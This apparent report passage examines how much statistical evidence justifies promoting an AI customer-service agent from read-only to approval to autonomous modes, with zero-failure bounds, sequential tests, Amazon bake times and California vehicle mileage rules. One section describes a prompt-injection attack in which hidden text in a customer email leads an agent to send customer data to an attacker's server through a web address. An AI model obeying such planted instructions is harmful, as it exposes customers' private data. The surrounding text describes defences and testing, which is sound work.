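The agent's questions go unanswered too. If it needs a "yes" before it acts, as in Sierra's simulated shop, it can't get one, because the customer never sees the question. A shop could have a simulated customer continue the conversation from the agent's draft, but simulated customers make many mistakes of their own. For systems that talk to patients directly, Poursoltan and colleagues look to recordings and transcripts of the system's own conversations, which don't exist until it is live.

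A read-only agent doesn't carry out write actions either. The log may show that it intended to refund $40 to a gift card, but not whether it would fill in the payment tool's fields correctly or pay twice after a time-out. AWS's system also hides forbidden tools from the agent, on the grounds that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. This is sensible protection, but two weeks without an attempted refund are then no evidence of how the agent will use the refund tool once it has access.

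### Carrying the record to the next level

How much the evidence from one level tells us about the agent's behaviour at the next depends on how much the work changes. Moving from shadow mode to approval mode changes fairly little, since the agent still writes drafts for staff, so a good record in shadow mode is a reasonable argument for the move. Letting the agent send replies without approval changes much more. Bad results carry over better than good ones. For example, an agent that misunderstands the returns policy while it can only read will still misunderstand it when it can pay refunds.

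The Zurich hospital's experience shows how wide the gap can be. For nine months after the 13 silent months, a scheduling coordinator phoned some of the patients with a high predicted risk to remind them of their appointments. McMahon and colleagues compared 274 of these patients with 460 similar ones who got no call. Of the patients who were called, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of those who were not.

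Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the phone. Those who did were less likely to miss the appointment than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer their phone may also be more reliable about appointments. The silent run measured how well the model identified patients at risk, but it involved no phone calls, so it could not show whether calling patients would make them more likely to attend.

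Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, states the general rule that evidence can justify an agent's authority only if it is valid and applies to the present situation. In his example, a trading agent passed its tests under certain market conditions. In a severe disruption, those results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the agent's authority should be reduced. Likewise, the shop's read-only log is still accurate after promotion, but it describes an agent that had no refund tool. Shajari tested his software only in simulated trading, so the case for the rule depends more on its logic than on results.

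Medical papers divide the questions between stages in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) assigns missing data, delays and performance in different groups of patients to the silent phase. It leaves usability, overrides and excessive trust in the tool to later studies in which doctors see the output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) adds a further study with a comparison group to find out whether patients are better off.

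### Requests too rare to turn up

Even for behaviour that a read-only period can test, the right request has to arrive. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 comes from someone closing the account of a relative who has died. If requests arrive independently of one another, the chance that none appears in 2,800 conversations is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{2800}\approx 0.57$$

So the shop is more likely than not to finish the two weeks without seeing a single case. The same calculation for other frequencies gives:

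| How often the request occurs | Expected cases in 2,800 conversations | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.56 | 57% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.14 | 87% |

The shop would need about 15,000 conversations, or 75 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such request. If it ran the agent on only 10% of its conversations for two weeks, it would have a 95% chance of seeing none. A shop also gets many kinds of rare request. If twenty kinds each occurred once in 5,000 conversations, the shop would miss about eleven of them on average, even if it ran the agent on every conversation for two weeks. Real requests also come in clusters, for example after a product recall, so any given two weeks are more likely to contain none.

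At the Toronto children's hospital, Yan and colleagues set the length of a silent trial partly by how often the outcome occurs. A shop that did the same would work out how many conversations it would need to observe to cover the rarest request it cares about. Collecting that many could take far longer than two weeks.

Waiting is a slow way to find rare cases, though. A year of old tickets at 200 a day contains 73,000 conversations, including about 15 of the one-in-5,000 kind. The shop can run the agent on these old tickets if it first removes the later entries that reveal the answer. It can also write its own test cases, or have staff keep handling rare types of request after promotion, as long as it can recognise those requests when they arrive. The review of atrial fibrillation treatment recommends using the silent phase to count how often a model encounters patients it doesn't support,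 and a shop could likewise count the requests that fit none of the types it has tested.

### What can go wrong while the agent only reads

The Cloud Security Alliance rates the read-only level as the lowest risk but lists three possible harms: disclosure of information, incorrect analysis and resource consumption. Disclosure is the most serious for a shop, because its agent reads names, addresses and order histories. If the agent puts one customer's address into a private note on another customer's ticket, staff who had no reason to see the address can now read it. A hurried colleague could also send it to the other customer, because Freshdesk has a button that copies a shadow draft into the reply editor. The logs also contain personal data, so the shop needs rules for who may read them and how long it keeps them.

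Customers' messages can also contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's email as text, and may follow commands in the email as if they came from the shop. An attacker might write, in white letters on a white background, that the agent should list the last ten orders from the same street. In shadow mode, the list would end up in a private note that the attacker can't read. But if the agent has a "read" tool that can open web pages, the attacker could use the hidden text to make it open an address on the attacker's server with the customer data written into the address. The data would then leave the shop even though the agent had changed no record and sent no message, so a read-only agent should have access only to the sources it needs, and no general web access.

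Shajari argues that an action that only retrieves information should not get automatic approval, because it may still disclose data or use up resources. AWS's filters search the agent's tool calls for passwords, keys and known injection phrases, and immediately block any call that contains an injection phrase. AWS describes these filters as a first pass and relies on separate rules outside the agent to stop what they miss.

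Two weeks without an incident are poor evidence that an agent can resist such attacks, because nobody may have tried one. AWS therefore tests each new version before release with injections and requests for confidential data, and rejects the version if the agent makes a single unauthorised tool call. The shop can send its agent similar messages during the read-only period, using invented customer records so that a successful attack doesn't expose real customers' data.

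## How much a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent is now in approval mode, and staff have released its first ten refund drafts without a correction. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong would still produce this record 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. Ten clean drafts are therefore weak evidence that the agent's error rate is below 10%.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that any one case goes wrong. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance that $n$ in a row all go right is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and treat every higher rate as ruled out with 95% confidence:

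$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gets the short form, 3 divided by the number of cases, by taking logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, but only for more than 30 cases. For ten cases the rule gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

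| Clean cases in a row | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors a day at that limit, with 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52 |
| 20 | 14% | 28 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |

Newlin sets thresholds of ten and twenty runs, and AWS uses a window of 50 actions, so the first three rows show the most that a perfect score under those rules can prove.

After ten clean drafts, the 95% upper limit on an agent's error rate is 26%, but the true rate is probably much lower. A shop that used 26% as an estimate in a cost calculation might reject the agent in favour of an older one known to be wrong 10% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions in this way, and recommends starting from what is already known. Suppose similar agents have led the shop to expect an error rate of about 5%, expressed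 as a Beta(1, 19) distribution, a curve with a mean of 5% and a long tail. Ten clean drafts lower the mean to 3.3% and the 95% limit to just under 10%. Most of that reassurance comes from the earlier agents, though, since the limit was already 15% before the first draft.

### Eight weeks without a critical incident

The Agentic Trust Framework's last condition counts weeks, and the same reasoning applies to time. If critical incidents occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance of none in $t$ days is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this to 5% gives

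$$\lambda\approx\frac{3}{t}=\frac{3}{56}\ \text{per day}$$

Eight weeks without a critical incident rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 19 days. An agent that averages one a month would still have a 15% chance of causing none in that time. To rule out more than one a year with the same confidence, the shop would need three years without an incident.

The figure also applies only to the share of customers the agent served while the shop collected the record. If the agent served 10% of customers for those eight weeks and then serves all of them, one incident every 19 days becomes one every two days.

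### A streak that can start again

The bound for ten clean cases assumes that the shop looks at ten cases once. Under Newlin's rule a correction resets the count to zero and the agent tries again, as often as it needs to. To see how long this takes, let $p$ now be the chance that a task goes *right*, and $E_r$ the average number of tasks before a streak of $r$. The agent first needs a streak of $r-1$, then does one more task, and with probability $1-p$ has to start over:

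$$E_r=E_{r-1}+1+(1-p)E_r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E_r=\frac{p^{-r}-1}{1-p}$$

| Share of tasks that go wrong | Average tasks before 10 clean in a row | Average tasks before 20 clean in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 22 |
| 5% | 13 | 36 |
| 10% | 19 | 72 |
| 30% | 115 | 4,174 |

An agent that is wrong 30% of the time will take about 115 runs to get ten clean ones in a row. It will make about 34 errors on the way, and a reviewer who looks only at the last ten runs will see none of them. For Newlin's main example, a weekly post of figures, 115 runs would take more than two years, so a poor agent is unlikely to qualify. The shop's agent gets through 115 conversations in about 14 hours. Newlin never lifts review for customer emails, but a shop that copied his ten-run threshold without that restriction would promote a very bad agent within a day.

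His spot checks of one output in five partly make up for this, because a material error sends the task back to full review. If reviewers notice every error in the outputs they check, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would alternate between about 19 tasks under review and 50 without it, so almost three quarters of its work would go out unapproved. An agent that is wrong 30% of the time would send out about 13% of its work unapproved. The complete rule is therefore fairly good at holding back a terrible agent but poor at holding back a mediocre one.

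*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the same weakness in tests of a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. If engineers keep repeating a test, the software will eventually pass, however unreliable it is and even if nobody fixes a fault.

### Short windows and acceptance rates

A fault that affects 1% of actions has about a 60% chance of not appearing in AWS's 50-action window ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$). At five tool calls per conversation, as in the tablet refund, those 50 actions could come from ten conversations. A fault that affects 1% of conversations would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in those ten.

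A rule requiring over 95% acceptance in four weeks is a different kind of rule, because it tolerates errors. It is statistically strong in the busy shop, where an agent whose drafts need correction 6% of the time would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing on 5,600 independent drafts. But at 200 drafts a day, an agent could pass with almost ten drafts needing correction every day, and once staff stop approving each reply, those drafts would go to customers uncorrected.

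In the shop with one conversation a day, an agent that needed one correction in 28 drafts could still have an error rate of up to 16%, at 95% confidence. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time would pass about one time in five.

### When the correction rate has to fall

The Digital Apprentice combines its conditions in one formula:

$$\text{Graduate}(L_i\to L_{i+1})\iff (C_1\wedge C_2)\wedge(\neg\text{Scorer}\vee Q_1)\wedge(H_{\text{auth}}=1)$$

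$C_1$ is the fall in the correction rate over three windows, $C_2$ is the limit on that rate, $Q_1$ is the quality requirement for companies with a validated scorer, and $H_{\text{auth}}$ is the human authorisation.

$C_1$ blocks an agent that never needed a correction, and it can also block one that made mistakes at first and then stopped. The second agent has three windows to earn promotion. After that, both sides of the comparison are zero, so it no longer qualifies.

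The condition also works badly for nearly perfect agents. With windows of 50 drafts and a limit of 5%, at most two corrections are allowed. If the agent's true correction rate stays constant, any apparent improvement is luck, and the chance of meeting $C_1$ and $C_2$ in a given window is as follows.

| True correction rate | Rate must be lower, as written | Rate must be no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
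| 1% | 27% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |

As written, the rule promotes an agent that needs correcting 5% of the time more readily than one that needs it 1% of the time. Replacing "lower" with "no higher" corrects the order. Under the original wording, the human who authorises promotions can't fix the problem, because the formula requires every condition and human approval can't override $C_1$. Weber and Taneja presumably wanted evidence that the agent learns from corrections, but an agent that needs no corrections can't provide that evidence.

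### Deciding the size of the test in advance

The simplest improvement on a streak is a fixed sample. The shop decides beforehand how many cases it will check and how many errors it will accept, then counts the errors in the whole sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies are wrong, it needs 299 cases with no errors, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. All three versions give the same protection against a bad agent, but a good agent is more likely to pass the longer ones. One with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass the first version 74% of the time and the last 97% of the time. Collecting 628 conversations takes the busy shop just over three days.

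A fixed sample wastes effort when the answer is obvious early. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every case, and Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, apply sequential testing to systems whose failure would be dangerous. The shop names an error rate it would be happy with, say 1%, and one it would not accept, say 5%. After each case it asks how much more likely the result would be from the bad agent than from the good one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score:

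$$\text{error: } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01}\approx +1.61\qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx -0.041$$

If the shop accepts a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision, it promotes the agent when the score falls to −2.94 and holds it back when the score reaches +2.94. An agent that makes no errors qualifies after 72 cases. For each error, it needs another 39 correct cases to qualify. If it makes two errors in the first eight cases, the test ends and the shop holds it back.

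A good agent needs a little over 100 cases on average, while a fixed sample with the same risks would need 181 and allow at most four errors. The main advantage over a streak is that an error stays in the score, so an agent can't erase it by starting again. That protection disappears if the shop restarts the test whenever the agent fails.

### How much a failure should add

The count should arguably restart after an error, because staff usually fix the cause and the earlier record then describes a different agent. Littlewood and Wright encountered the strictest form of this argument in the case of a utility that wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that its reactor's shutdown software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed once, the engineers had to remove the fault, and the proposal was to repeat the whole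 test on the repaired software.

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after a fix can be too lenient. Restarting gives the software no credit for its earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. An early failure is evidence of poor quality in general, and fixing one fault doesn't remove that evidence. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and update it with the whole record. Software that fails on demand 1,000 must then complete 5,635 more without a failure, and software that fails on the first demand must complete 6,634 more.

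The same method gives these totals for a shop that wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies are wrong:

| Errors so far | Total conversations needed, including those already done |
|---|---|
| 0 | 298 |
| 1 | 472 |
| 2 | 627 |
| 3 | 772 |

Suppose the agent makes its first error in conversation 50. The shop fixes the cause, and the agent now needs 422 more clean conversations instead of the original 298. If it makes another error 200 conversations later, at conversation 250, it needs 377 more. At 200 conversations a day, it could finish on the fourth day. If the first error comes in conversation 290 instead, the agent needs only 182 more clean conversations.

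Littlewood and Wright consider that last result too generous for safety-critical systems. They prefer a rule that asks directly how likely the system is to work without failure for some period ahead. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next $m$ cases are clean after $n$ clean ones is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If the shop wants a 90% chance of a full day (200 conversations) without a serious error, it first needs 1,799 clean conversations, which takes nine days. With one error on the record, the total rises to 3,697. An error in conversation 500 would therefore mean another 3,197 clean conversations, or 16 days. Under this rule, a failure at any point makes the next test longer than the one before.

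In their version for continuous operation, if $t$ units of time have passed without a failure, the chance of another $t_0$ without one is $t/(t+t_0)$. After the Framework's eight weeks without a failure, the chance of eight more is therefore 50%. A shop can expect better odds if it has good reasons, apart from those eight weeks, to trust its agent.

Both rules assume that a repair does not change the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright admit that this is pessimistic if the repair works and optimistic if it introduces a new fault, a possibility they could not model. New faults are a real risk for an agent that runs on written instructions, because a new sentence about return windows may change how it answers questions about gift vouchers.

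None of these methods is practical for proving very low error rates. To show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 ends in disaster, the busy shop would need about 300,000 clean conversations, which would take four years. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that, for critical software generally, the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

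### Counting a wrong refund as more than a wrong date

So far every error has counted the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight rule violations by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Suppose two agents handle 1,000 conversations each. One breaks a minor rule 40 times, perhaps by skipping an identity question when it makes no difference. The other makes ten serious errors, such as paying a refund to a stranger. Both score 0.99 because the score counts four minor violations as equal to one serious one, a weighting few shops would agree with.

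Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average can hide a rare catastrophe. AWS sets a separate minimum for the same reason. A shop can go further and give each class of error its own test. It might tolerate wrong delivery days in 2% of replies, but require 300 refunds without a serious mistake. If one conversation in ten involves a refund, that takes 3,000 conversations, or 15 days at 200 conversations a day. The Framework's two-week period is about as long, but it comes before the agent can prepare refunds.

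Refunds deserve the extra attention because wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests. However, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones.

### The same task twenty times

A live record contains each conversation only once, so the shop can't tell whether a success was typical or lucky. A benchmark can repeat the same task, and pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of $k$ independent attempts. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the measure comes from the original version of Sierra's benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts.

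Later models succeed more often, but they are still less likely to succeed on every repeated attempt than on a single one. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains agents on generated tasks, reports that one of its models succeeded 81.6% of the time on one attempt but only 56.1% of the time on all four attempts in the retail part of the newer benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, in which 18 models were given 507 tasks from retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two internal help desks, with 20 attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success only if the database ended up exactly right.

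| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |

Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks (47.5%) on all 20 attempts, failed 106 every time and had mixed results on the remaining 160. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have solved far less than 0.1% of them on all 20 attempts, so its errors cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5.4 has almost the same success rate but had mixed results on 334 tasks. Clustered failures are easier for a shop to manage, because it can find the types of request the agent can't handle and leave them to staff. With GPT-5.4's pattern, one clean pass through a type of request is much weaker evidence that the next will succeed.

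These percentages don't apply directly to the shop, because the tasks are deliberately hard, the simulated customers always cooperate, and two of the five domains serve employees. But Li and colleagues also found that in 81% of failed attempts, across 12 models, the agent had changed something in the database and finished normally, so a record counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed failures like these.

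Tasks that depend on company knowledge are harder still. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a banking version of Sierra's benchmark in which the agent isn't given the policy up front, and cites published results of around 25% for leading models on a single attempt. Even with the relevant documents in the agent's instructions, the best models reach only about 40%.

Newlin's rule concerns different instances of the same kind of task, and *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) comes closest to testing performance across such instances. It drew ten instances of each task type in ServiceNow, a program for managing office requests, and calculated how often an agent would get all ten right. For an agent using a command line, the rate was 69.4% for catalogue orders and 55.0% for filling in new forms, but 0% for every category that required reading or computing a displayed value.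 A streak on one kind of task is therefore very weak evidence of reliability on another, which supports Newlin's decision to count each task separately.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with five runs per task, including 26 airline tasks they considered free of grading errors. They score a task's consistency as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.04 if three of the five succeed. Consistency was low across all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. The sample of tasks is small, but the results give the shop a reason to test several wordings of the same question. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require a minimum consistency, which a count of clean conversations doesn't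 measure, before a customer-service agent leaves its pilot.

### When errors come together

The rule of 3/$n$ requires independent events with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's textbook extract *Case Summary*. Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation even for a reactor, where emergencies are far apart. It is less plausible for the shop's conversations, which are minutes apart and often draw on the same help article.

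A shop's agent might be right in every conversation on nine days out of ten and wrong in every conversation on the tenth, perhaps because a stock database sometimes fails to update. Its long-run error rate would be 10%. If it had ten conversations on its first morning and errors were independent, it would have a 35% chance of getting them all right. Because the errors all fall on the same days, the chance is 90%, and after a clean morning the shop would know almost nothing about the bad days.

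Failures that cluster by type of request, as in the benchmarks, are less of a problem for the bound. If the agent always fails one type that makes up 5% of requests, and requests arrive independently in their usual proportions, each conversation has a 5% chance of going wrong and the bound holds. The bound doesn't hold if requests of the same type arrive in bunches or the proportions change after promotion. For example, a bound calculated from a quiet month doesn't cover the weeks after a product recall.

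Survey statisticians have a rough correction for bunching. If $n$ cases come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, the cases are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 300 clean conversations that came in 30 groups of ten, each group about the same problem. With $\rho=0.5$ they are worth about 55, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to just over 5%. With $\rho=1$ they are worth 30, and the limit is almost 10%. The shop rarely knows $\rho$, but it can reduce the problem by drawing its 300 cases at random from several weeks of conversations instead of taking the next 300 that arrive.

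## Why there is a minimum time as well as a minimum number of cases

The shop with 200 conversations a day collects 300 in a day and a half. If its agent gets all 300 right, and the conversations are independent of one another, its error rate is probably below 1%. The Agentic Trust Framework would still keep the agent at the read-only level for two weeks, and Woodruff's article doesn't explain why. It may be worth waiting longer than a day and a half because some requests arrive only on certain days, some errors are noticed weeks after the agent makes them, and staff need time to read the record and fix what they find.

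### Requests that depend on the date

Suppose the shop's courier doesn't deliver on Sundays and the agent doesn't know this. A customer who asks on a Saturday when her parcel will come is told "tomorrow". If the shop collects its 300 conversations on a Monday and Tuesday, this error can't appear in any of them. A two-week period includes two Saturdays, with about 400 conversations in total on those two days. The Framework's periods are all whole weeks, so each includes every day of the week equally often.

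Monthly events are harder to catch. Suppose the shop also sells a coffee subscription and charges customers' cards on the 1st, which brings in a wave of questions from people who thought they had cancelled. A month has 30.4 days on average, so the chance that a two-week period with a random starting date includes the 1st is

$$\frac{14}{30.4}\approx 0.46$$

A four-week period has a 92% chance of including the 1st of the month, and a period must last at least 31 days to be certain of including it. An eight-week period always includes the 1st at least once, and includes it twice about 84% of the time. A shop that can wait only two weeks can start on the 25th so that the period includes the 1st.

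Some faults affect whole days and occur at random. For example, if a stock database fails to update on one day in ten, an agent that depends on it has an 81% chance of avoiding the fault for two days and a 23% chance of avoiding it for two weeks. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 days, however many conversations the agent handles each day.

No realistic minimum time covers a yearly event like the Christmas rush. The shop can use old tickets for that, as it can for other rare requests, and have staff check more of the agent's work during its first December.

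### Errors that surface late

If the agent tells a customer on day 10 that she has 60 days to return a parcel, when the limit is 30, she might send it back on day 45. The shop then learns of the error 35 days after the agent made it. Another customer may not notice that her refund never arrived until she reads her next monthly card statement. She may then dispute the original payment through her bank, which takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback).

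Delays like these leave the record incomplete when the period ends. If errors take ten days to surface, only conversations from the first four days of a two-week period have had time to produce a complaint by the end. In the busy shop, that is 800 of 2,800 conversations. With a delay of 35 days, even the Framework's eight-week period gives a full record of only the first three weeks.

The delay before customers complain about an error can't justify a long read-only period, because customers never see the agent's replies during that period and staff can find the errors as fast as they can read. In approval mode, the delay matters only for errors that reviewers overlook. It matters most once the agent sends replies or pays refunds without approval.

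Some errors never come to light on their own. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her return window has closed, she may believe it and keep the item. However long the shop waits, it will find such an error only if someone reads the conversation.

### Time to read and repair

If a staff member takes three minutes to compare the agent's draft with a colleague's reply and check both against the policy, reviewing 300 conversations takes 15 hours, or about two working days. Reviewing all 2,800 from a two-week period would take one person three and a half weeks. The shop therefore has to read a sample or assign more people.

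A minimum time also allows reviewers to fix problems and check whether the fixes work. Suppose a reviewer notices on the third day that the agent has no article on gift wrapping, and a colleague finishes one on the fifth. If two customers a day ask about gift wrapping, the question will come up roughly 18 more times in the remaining nine days, which is enough to see whether the article helped. If the period had ended after 300 conversations, the agent would have moved to the next stage before anyone found the problem.

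A minimum time makes this work possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does it. AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* describes an old project at Amazon which found that new code took 16 days on average to reach customers, and spent almost 14 of them waiting for someone to start the next step. A two-week read-only period in which nobody opens the log similarly delays the agent without the shop learning anything about it.

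### A rule that combines the reasons

Let $n$ be the number of cases the shop needs before a promotion and $v$ the number its agent handles per day. Let $C$ be the length in days of the business cycle it wants to cover, and $D$ the number of days before an error comes to light, whether through staff review or a complaint. A simple minimum time is the longest of the three:

$$T=\max\left(\frac{n}{v},\;C,\;D\right)$$

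This is too lenient when errors surface slowly. If $D$ is 35 days and the shop waits 35 days, only the conversations from the first day have had their full time to produce a complaint. A stricter version first collects the cases over a whole cycle and then waits for the last of them:

$$T_{\text{strict}}=\max\left(\frac{n}{v},\;C\right)+D$$

The table applies both versions to the busy shop and to one whose agent handles 10 conversations a day. The busy shop's agent would also handle 10 a day if it received only 5% of the shop's conversations. Each promotion requires 300 cases, and for the last one they must all be refunds, which make up one conversation in ten. The cycles and delays are assumed, and a real shop would use its own.

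| Promotion | Cycle | Delay | Time to collect the cases, at 200 / 10 a day | Longest of the three, at 200 / 10 a day | Strict version, at 200 / 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From read-only to approval mode | 7 days | 3 days | 1.5 / 30 days | 7 / 30 days | 10 / 33 days |
| From approval mode to acting within limits | 31 days | 14 days | 1.5 / 30 days | 31 / 31 days | 45 / 45 days |
| From acting within limits to acting alone | 31 days | 35 days | 15 / 300 days | 35 / 300 days | 66 / 335 days |

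The busy shop reaches 300 drafts long before the month is over, so its wait always depends on the minimum time, which allows for complaints that arrive late. The small shop usually has to wait longer to collect enough cases, and for refunds this takes most of a year. The Framework's eight weeks would give it about 56 refunds, and even if none contained an error, that would rule out only error rates above about 5%. The shop would do better to leave refunds in approval mode, since there is only about one a day and a member of staff can check it in about a minute.

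The busy shop's waits are in the same range as the Framework's 14, 28 and 56 days, and they also get longer with each level. This supports the Framework only weakly, because other assumptions would give different numbers. A shop without monthly billing could cut the second wait to 14 days, or 21 in the strict version.

### Bake time at Amazon

Software companies have long faced a similar problem when they release new code. Engineers call the wait after each step of a release "bake time", and the best documented example comes from Amazon. In comments to NIST, AWS (2021) reproduced in full a June 2020 article by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori. At the time of the article, AWS ran its services in 24 geographic regions. Releasing to one place at a time would have been safest but could have taken weeks, so its teams released in waves of increasing size.

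| Step | Where the new code runs | Typical minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, at the start of every wave | At most 10% of requests in the region or part of it | 1 hour |
| First wave | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Second wave | One region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Three regions, then up to twelve, then the rest | 2 to 4 hours after each |

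With extra waits inside each wave, a typical change reaches every region in four or five business days. Changes to larger or more critical services take longer.

The waits also require a minimum number of requests, in Liguori's example at least 100 to a particular function. By then customers have probably used all of the new code, but 100 requests are too few to prove that it is reliable. The waits last hours to catch what she calls "slow burning" faults, which don't show up immediately, especially when few people are using the service. For example, a program that gradually uses up its computer's memory may run well for hours before it crashes.

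During the wait, monitoring software checks for failed requests, slow responses and overloaded machines. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the previous version. The shop has no alarm that goes off when the agent gives a customer the wrong return window, and it can't take back what the agent said. The shop therefore can't use Amazon's hours to decide how long its agent should wait, but requiring both a minimum time and a minimum number of cases makes sense for the shop too.

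Liguori says Amazon found these waits a good balance between the risk of a widespread failure and the speed of delivery. She doesn't report how many faults appeared in the first hour compared with the twelfth. The article is good evidence of what a large company does and why, but it doesn't show that waiting 12 hours works better than waiting six.

Amazon lets a team shorten the waits for an urgent security fix, but its most senior engineers must examine the change first, and the team then holds back other changes and watches the release closely. Normally, releases start only during working hours, and many teams also avoid Fridays and late afternoons, because some faults take hours to appear and staff are harder to reach at night or at the weekend. A shop could likewise avoid promoting its agent on a Friday and decide in advance who may shorten a wait.

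### Waits that shrink and waits that grow

Amazon's longest wait comes early, after the first region, whereas the Framework's periods double from level to level. This is mostly because Amazon releases the same code to more customers at each step, while the Framework gives the agent more authority. What Amazon learns in the first regions also applies to the later ones, and AWS explains that the early waits are longer because that is when the team builds confidence in the change. An agent's record at one level can't fully show how it will use the authority it gains at the next.

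Both schedules put the longest wait right after the step at which a fault can first do widespread damage. Amazon's 12-hour wait comes after the new code first serves a whole region, and the Framework's eight-week wait comes after the agent first acts without approval.

The strongest reason for lengthening the waits is that errors take longer to find as staff check less of the agent's work. Reviewers can find a bad draft the same day, but once the agent answers customers directly, the shop may not learn of an error until a customer returns a parcel on day 45. This justifies a longer wait at the third level than at the first, but not doubling the wait each time. If staff kept reading a good sample of the agent's conversations every day, they would find many errors sooner, and the eight-week wait could be shorter.

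When a shop increases only the agent's exposure, Amazon's pattern fits better. At 1% exposure, the busy shop's agent handles two conversations a day and needs 150 days to reach 300 cases. At 10% it needs 15 days, and at full exposure it needs a day and a half. Requiring a fixed number of cases therefore makes the early waits the longest without a separate rule. Few companies would wait 150 days, so in practice the shop would accept fewer cases at 1% or start at a higher share.

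### Test miles in California

California sets a minimum mileage rather than a minimum time for self-driving vehicles, whose makers need a new permit at each stage. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* for testing requires the maker of an ordinary car to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver at the wheel before testing without one. Its *Order to Adopt* for deployment then requires 50,000 miles without a driver before the maker can offer a driverless service. Slow vehicles need 10,000 miles at each stage, and heavy trucks need 500,000. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), trucks must cover at least 200,000 of the million miles across the two stages in California.

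The department adopted these rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others were to follow over the following months, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists the regulations as in force, with the emergency response provisions applying since 1 July.

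Unlike the Framework, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains where its number comes from. The 50,000 miles are based on test data from companies that had already received driverless permits. This gives the figure an empirical basis, but it doesn't show how many miles it takes to find a dangerous fault. Even 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only rates above about one crash in 17,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drove 10,000 miles a year would crash about every 20 months. The department also requires makers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and it decides each application individually.

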